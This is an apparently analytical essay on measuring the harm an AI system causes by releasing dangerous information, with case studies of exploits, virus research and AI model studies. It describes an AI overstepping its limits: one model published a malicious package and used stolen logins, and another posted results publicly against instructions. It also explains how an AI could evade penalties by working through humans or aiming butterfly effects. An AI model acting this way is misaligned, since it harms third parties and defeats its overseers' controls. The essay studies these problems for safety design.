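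An AI might publish an exploit with a partial fix because criminals were about to release it without one. If the AI's version harmed some people but the criminals' version would have harmed them more, the harm would not be strict. But it would be strict if the AI could have prevented the attacks by telling the software company privately. Whether the harm is strict depends on which options the designer includes, so an AI should not be able to excuse a release by leaving the safer option out of its model.

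| Account | Points attributed to the AI over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Legal doctrine, if all misuse is deliberate | 0 |
| But-for test, if the same would-be attackers exist either way | 13.7 |
| Counterfactual harm, if the same would-be attackers exist either way | 13.7 |
| Degree of blame, if attackers can use any copy | 24.4 |
| Counterfactual harm, if the two futures are independent | 26.7 |
| Halpern's 2015 definition, if attackers always use the AI's copy | 33.2 |
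| Beckers and colleagues' definition, if attackers always use the AI's copy | 33.2 |

The last row gives the probability that the AI harms somebody, because the definition only covers whether an act was harmful. Beckers and colleagues argue that this has to be settled before asking how much harm there was. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) addresses the amount of harm, using the same kind of comparison between an act and its alternative.

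Most of the disagreement concerns rediscovery. Counting 33.2 points fits the intuition that a thief isn't excused because someone else would have committed the theft. The 13.7-point figure measures how much risk the AI would remove by staying silent. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to prove that a definition of cause is right, and that the most anyone can do is show that it is useful. How useful a definition is for an impact measure depends, as the choice of baseline does, on how far the designer trusts the forecast of rediscovery.

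### Butterfly effects

If other people's choices count, the AI must still be able to ignore choices that it affects by chance. Naiff and Goel point out that lifting a finger may eventually change the weather enough to delay a conception by seconds, so that a genetically different person is born. Daniel Filan notes that even the heat from a computer could have such effects. If they all counted, no act would have a low impact.

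Armstrong and Levinstein count only effects that are predictable beforehand, so a voter's choice of breakfast has a low impact even if it ends up swinging an election. If the AI gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning whether the voter eats apricots or biscuits, the difference in probability is zero. They add that an AI's limited foresight helps to separate inadvertent effects from large, deliberate ones, because an effect the AI can't predict leaves the two probabilities close together.

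Expected counterfactual harm can count even the choice of breakfast as harmful. Suppose biscuits are the default, and Alice has a 50% chance of winning after either breakfast, with the two outcomes independent. There is then a 25% chance that she loses after the apricots but would have won after the biscuits. For a supporter who values her victory at 1, serving apricots causes an expected harm of 0.25 and an equal expected benefit. A sufficiently harm-averse AI would therefore always serve biscuits. A measure based on differences in probability avoids this problem, because Alice's chance of winning is the same either way.

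Victoria Krakovna sees a dilemma in whether to penalise an AI for unpredictable effects. Penalising them would make every act high impact, because even taking a different route to work may change who is born. But if they aren't penalised, an AI may cause butterfly effects on purpose and use them to exert influence. People can safely ignore such effects because they can't aim them, but an AI with much better foresight might be able to aim them.

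The dilemma depends largely on whose predictions the measure uses. Suppose the AI knows the voter so well that it gives Alice a 90% chance of winning with apricots and 10% with biscuits, while its designers would say 50% either way. A penalty based on the designers' predictions is zero, so the AI can choose the winner without being penalized. A penalty based on the AI's own predictions is 0.8. The AI can't deliberately use an effect that it can't predict at all, so the penalty should use predictions at least as good as those the AI uses to plan.

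This closes the loophole but makes the AI less useful as it becomes more capable, because more of its ordinary acts will have large effects that it can predict. The easiest solution Krakovna sees is to limit how well the AI can model the effects of its actions, although she accepts that this would also make it less useful. The limit would also make publishing hazardous information look harmless to the AI, because an AI that can't model how people would react to a document can't predict that they might misuse it. Filan is more interested in methods for looking inside a system to tell whether it is deliberately optimising for some part of the world it should leave alone, but he thinks they might require several advances in philosophy.

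### Predictable in kind

A release passes Armstrong and Levinstein's test because the kind of misuse is predictable, even though who will commit it, when and where are not. But the measure has to add up the risk from all readers before testing whether it is large enough to matter. Suppose a million people read the document and each has about a one in 50 million chance of misusing it in a given year. A measure that ignored every effect with a probability below one in a million would ignore every reader, and so miss the whole risk.

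Insurers add up small risks in the same way to estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Adding up the breakfast's effects across many possible voters or dates would not make it a high-impact act, because the total would not reveal a hidden change in Alice's chance of winning.

Requiring a known culprit would also let the AI avoid the penalty. If the AI sent an exploit to one identified criminal, the measure could trace the resulting harm to that person. If it posted the exploit publicly instead, the harm might be just as likely, but no individual reader would be likely to cause it. The AI would therefore have a reason to release the exploit publicly.

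Foreseeability does not provide a sharp limit, however, because even a street map makes some burglaries slightly easier. The chemistry teacher and the AI that publishes a pathogen method both increase what other people can do, but they differ in how much they add to the risk of serious harm. A measure can reflect this difference by estimating the added risk, whereas a rule that classifies each harm as foreseeable or unforeseeable needs a cutoff.

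### Leaving other people's choices out

A designer might still prefer to leave the effects of other people's choices out of the penalty, because those choices are hard to predict. An AI with a harmful goal would then have a reason to work through people. Suppose an AI receives a reward of 1 if a rival company's network fails. If it attacks the network itself, it is certain to succeed and receives a penalty of μ, for a total of 1 − μ. If it publishes an exploit, there is a 33.2% chance that somebody else brings the network down, and the penalty is zero. The AI therefore attacks the network itself if μ is below about 0.67. If μ is larger, it publishes the exploit instead, and raising the penalty further doesn't stop it.

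Naiff and Goel warn that an AI penalized for gaining power could also evade the penalty by persuading a human to do its bidding, instead of building a second AI to do it. The human's decision might be free and deliberate in the legal sense, especially if the AI used only true statements and fair payment. A measure that didn't count the effects of the human's choice would then miss the method the AI used to evade it.

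Counting every change in people's choices has the opposite fault, since an AI that recommends a good book would be penalized when people read it. A narrower rule would count other people's choices only when they lead to serious harm of a predictable kind, whether those people act carelessly or maliciously. This rule would cover the pathogen method and the exploit but not the book recommendation. It also would not penalize an AI for persuading a whole electorate to vote for Alice, unless the designer listed election results among the outcomes that count.

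## What past releases show about delay, foresight and replaceability

The penalty for a release depends on forecasts that the publication example assumes, such as a 2% yearly chance of misuse and a 10% yearly chance of rediscovery. Real releases give some evidence about how long harm takes, whether anyone could foresee it, and whether the information would have come out anyway. The cases are few, and most were releases by people rather than AIs. Even so, exploits and pathogens have turned out so differently that one set of numbers can't describe both.

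### Two releases of attack software

On 14 April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a collection of hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier for the flaw that the most damaging tool exploited, but many people had not installed it. According to Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017), one of the tools had infected more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries before the best-known attack started.

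That attack was WannaCry, which began on 12 May, four weeks after the release. It locked people's files and demanded a ransom. NHS England estimated that British hospitals lost more than 19,000 appointments because of it. NotPetya followed on 27 June. It combined the same tool with other ways of spreading and destroyed data at companies in many countries. The White House assessed the damage at more than $10 billion. The US government later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

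Some people foresaw this kind of harm before the release. Gianpaolo Russo, a fellow at Indiana University, notes that the group first showed only screenshots of a list of codenamed files. Microsoft then cancelled its regular February updates and issued the patch in March. Russo infers that the tools' makers had recognised the danger from the list and warned Microsoft.

Forecasts made on the day of the leak were less steady. *Hackers Warn of ‘Microsoft Apocalypse’ After Latest NSA Leaks* (Roberts, 2017) reported the alarm, then was updated late that night with Microsoft's statement that it had already patched the flaws. Microsoft was right, but WannaCry still came four weeks later. A good forecast of misuse has to account for how slowly defenders act as well as what attackers intend.

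Defenders are still slow to patch. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that 45% of the IT service management providers it surveyed took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Attackers can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within days. In the publication example, a complete fix after one year kept the 20-year risk at 2.0%. If the fix never reached 45% of systems, and the yearly chance of misuse fell in proportion, from 2% to 0.9%, the 20-year risk would be 17.5%. That assumption is pessimistic, since slow organisations do patch eventually, but it shows that the risk depends heavily on how many systems get the fix.

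It is harder to tell whether the tool would have come out anyway. Russo argues that the March patch in effect disclosed the flaw, because a skilled attacker can work out from a patch what it fixes. Security researchers later reported that a Chinese hacking group had used the exploit since March 2016. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where would-be attackers get the knowledge even if nobody publishes it. They think this is common for software flaws, which are normally easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make.

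But a year of private use by one group caused nothing on the scale of WannaCry. The public release gave a finished tool to everyone, including people who could not have built it from the patch. Private possession and threats are therefore poor substitutes for publication when a designer estimates the baseline. Fortune's *A Group Linked to Leaking NSA Spying Tools Is Making Another Threat* (2017) reported that four days after WannaCry began, the Shadow Brokers said they would sell more hacking code from June. An AI that held the same code could have used that threat to argue that staying silent would achieve nothing, but a sale to a few buyers would have spread the code much less than a public post.

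Mirai, a program that took over internet-connected devices such as cameras and used them to flood websites with traffic, is a similar case on a smaller scale. Its creators had already attacked several targets when one of them posted the source code on a hacker forum on 30 September 2016. Three weeks later, attackers used a variant of Mirai against Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, making Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for much of a day. It is uncertain how much of that harm the posting caused, because criminals already had the program. Its longer-term effect is clearer, since other people went on building variants from the published code after the creators pleaded guilty in 2017.

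### Research on dangerous viruses

Biology has produced fierce arguments about publication, but no publicly known attack that used the disputed results.

In 2001, an Australian team working on a way to control mouse populations reported that an altered mousepox virus killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so readers worried that someone might use the same method to make smallpox resistant to vaccines. In the debate that Lewis and colleagues describe, the Australian government thought it was safer to publish, partly because another group might otherwise make a similar change without realising the danger. Critics replied that information about altering a virus like smallpox could only do harm. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on drugs against smallpox, since it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough.

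Another group at the same institution said that the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the work. That is an argument for high replaceability, because others can reach a predictable result. But Lewis and colleagues also mention stories of researchers who got a surprising and possibly hazardous result, threw out their virus stocks and published nothing. If the stories are true, rediscovery doesn't always make information public, although it does in the publication example.

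In October 2005, one team published the last missing parts of the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, and another described a virus rebuilt from that sequence. The 1918 pandemic had killed at least 50 million people. Supporters of the work wanted to learn what had made the virus so deadly and to prepare for the next pandemic, and a US advisory board backed publication. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy called publishing the sequence extremely foolish and compared it to the design of a weapon.

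The dispute over the bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012 gives the best evidence of rediscovery. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in the United States and Japan did different experiments and reached the same general conclusion, that the virus could become transmissible between mammals. Each of the genetic changes in Fouchier's virus already existed in some natural strain, though no natural strain had them all, so the virus might have been evolving toward the same combination in nature. Each team could have said that withholding its results would make little difference. But the US government had funded the work, so one funding decision might have stopped both projects. This is a practical reason for Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to choose a policy for the whole field.

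The advisory board's attempt at secrecy also came late. Fouchier had presented his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board recommended against publication. Both papers appeared in 2012, after the board reconsidered. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public dispute this late can itself reveal to attackers which methods experts fear most.

Much the same happened with horsepox, another relative of smallpox. A Canadian team published its synthesis of the virus in January 2018, but journalists had reported it six months earlier. The team hoped for a safer smallpox vaccine and argued that governments should know that someone could recreate smallpox. Opponents said that safer vaccines already existed and that the paper made smallpox easier to recreate. By the time the paper came out, withholding it could have protected only the details, because the idea was already public.

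Ideas alone have had serious consequences. Lewis and colleagues give two examples in which warnings about biological weapons spread interest in them. When Western powers publicly renounced them in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan took this as a sign that the weapons were useful, and developed and used them in the Second World War. Decades later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a bioweapons programme. Neither case involved a technical method, so a filter that searched documents for dangerous details would have missed both.

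### Why the absence of a known attack is weak evidence

The four virus publications have led to no known misuse, but this does not prove the critics wrong. The table shows how likely such a record would be if each publication carried the 2% yearly chance of misuse from the publication example.

| Publication | Full years in public by December 2026 | Chance of no misuse so far, at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
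| Altered mousepox, 2001 | 25 | 60% |
| 1918 influenza sequence, 2005 | 21 | 65% |
| Bird flu transmission, 2012 | 14 | 75% |
| Horsepox synthesis, 2018 | 8 | 85% |
| All four, if independent | 68 | 25% |

Someone who initially thought it equally likely that all four were harmless or that each carried a 2% yearly risk should now give the second possibility a probability of about 20%. The record counts more strongly against much higher rates. At 10% a year, the chance of 68 years without harm would be below one in a thousand. But any rate under about 4.3% a year would leave at least a 5% chance of no harm in those 68 years.

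The record is almost useless for judging the risk of the worst outcomes. Suppose each publication has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing a pandemic that kills ten million people. The expected toll would be 10,000 deaths per publication per year, but there would still be a 93% chance of going 68 years without such a pandemic.

The calculation also assumes that people would know about any misuse. A state would keep a weapons programme secret, a failed attempt might leave no trace, and investigators might mistake a small deliberate outbreak for a natural one. A lack of past misuse is also a poor guide to future risk if the skills or equipment that attackers used to lack become easier to obtain.

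### A trial with novices

AI might make such skill easier to obtain, and one large laboratory experiment has tested this. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model part of the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models were the leading ones of June to August 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

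Four people in the first group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the second (6.6%). A penalty calculated from these rates alone would put the models' contribution to dangerous skill at minus 1.4 percentage points and would therefore count no harm from them.

The trial was too small to support that conclusion. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results suggested that models might help. People with models got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated about a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial help).

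The tasks were also easier than a real project in some ways, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials and nobody had to combine the steps into one continuous project. But participants could not study outside the sessions or ask an expert, which made the tasks harder, and many struggled to get accurate answers from the models. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

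*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for work at a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. Together, the two studies suggest that in 2025, a lack of practical skill at the bench was a bigger obstacle for novices than a lack of knowledge.

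No one knows how long that will last. Hong and colleagues expect people to get better at using models, and mention newer systems built for biology and tools that automate laboratory work. They caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. An AI that used the trial to forecast what readers could do with its document in 2030 would assume that neither the readers nor their tools had improved since the summer of 2025.

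### Small public acts by AI systems in 2026

In two incidents that developers disclosed in July 2026, an AI system posted something small in public and it spread to others. Neither involved the release of information that could cause mass casualties, but they show how quickly a post can take effect and that removing it undoes little of that effect.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first case. During a test of hacking ability, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry where programmers download code. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package sent the security company's login details back to the model, which used them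 to reach more of the company's systems. According to Anthropic, the model did not know that the security company existed when it uploaded the package.

Early in the test, the model correctly wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack. But the test instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access, and it concluded that the registry was part of a simulation. When automated scanners began to install the package, it assumed they were part of the simulation too. An impact measure that relied on the model's beliefs would have given the upload a penalty close to zero, even if the model had perfectly forecast what malicious packages do.

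The incident also shows why we should not expect to hear about every attack. Anthropic found it and two others only by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

In the second incident, the information itself spread. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that found a faster way to train a small language model, as part of a public contest. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on an internal channel, but it also posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it. Another AI, a model from Anthropic, produced one of the six.

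The content was harmless, and the contestants probably welcomed it. A dangerous method would have been just as hard to recall, because each new entry added another public copy of it. A rollout in which OpenAI deleted the post would have left out nearly all of the post's effect.

A third case shows how long it can take to identify the source of harm. In May 2026, more than 2,000 junk packages flooded RubyGems, a registry for the programming language Ruby, in two days, and its maintainers suspended new sign-ups for about four days. The source remained unclear until September, when three outside researchers attributed the packages to a swarm of OpenAI agents, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026). Their evidence included hundreds of package names containing "oai" and close similarities to how OpenAI agents behaved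 in another incident. If the researchers are right, a penalty that depended on people reporting harm would have arrived four months late.

### Withholding a discovery

Cases where developers withheld information also give some evidence of what happens without a release. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld its larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Within a year, two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their copy. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that the students wanted to show that withholding it was futile. The announcement therefore gave them a motive, so the rate of rediscovery depended partly on what OpenAI had said about what it was withholding.

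A much more serious case emerged in December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption.

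Two companies made discoveries of this kind within months of each other, which suggests that others will follow. The companies give the same reason for haste, noting that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. It is not public whether they found the same weaknesses, so the case is weaker evidence of rediscovery than the bird flu papers. Their announcement also carries an idea hazard, because it confirms that such weaknesses exist and that AI can help find them. They accepted that risk to give defenders time, and plan to move their own systems to the newer encryption by mid-2027.

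Anthropic did publish some of its cryptographic work. On 30 November, it released a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the newer standards. Experts said the attack falls far short of breaking either standard as used today, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. The two companies say the attack is unrelated to the weaknesses they withheld. A penalty on all cryptographic findings would have blocked the release of both the attack and the weaknesses, although only the weaknesses affected systems in use.

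Publishing a method for breaking the old encryption would also expose messages that people had sent years earlier. In *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026), the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. New encryption can protect future messages but not the copies that adversaries already hold.

### What a penalty should assume

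The speed of the software attacks suggests a much shorter timescale for exploits than for pathogens. Suppose a published exploit has a 50% chance of major misuse each month, and there is a 20% chance each month that someone else publishes it. With months in place of years, the formula from the publication example gives an extra risk of 65 percentage points after two months, 11 after a year and less than one after two years. A horizon of 20 years, which suits the pathogen, would make the exploit's penalty almost zero. Recording the date of the first misuse avoids this problem, as it did for the pathogen. A designer can't use the quiet record for pathogens to choose their horizon, so it has to depend on how long the danger is likely to last.

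In the software cases, people foresaw the kind of harm but not who would cause it. They misjudged how quickly others would patch and, in Anthropic's case, whether the network was real. Designers could guard against the second mistake by setting a minimum probability that any output will reach the real world. With a minimum of 10%, a model convinced that it was in a simulation would still face a tenth of the full penalty.

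Virus experts disagreed about the danger, and many still do, but their disagreement is a poor reason to ignore the risk. If half the experts put the yearly chance of misuse at 2% and the other half put it at 0.02%, the average extra risk over 20 years is 6.9 percentage points, about half the original 13.7. The weight needed to prevent publication rises only from 7.3 to about 14.

Two teams reached the bird flu result and students copied GPT-2, so the cases support some allowance for rediscovery. But others may find information and keep it private, as the NSA did with its exploit until it was stolen. If half of those who would rediscover the information never published it, the penalty would again be 20.6 points instead of 13.7. The cases therefore support assuming a low rate of rediscovery until others have published the information or are clearly about to.
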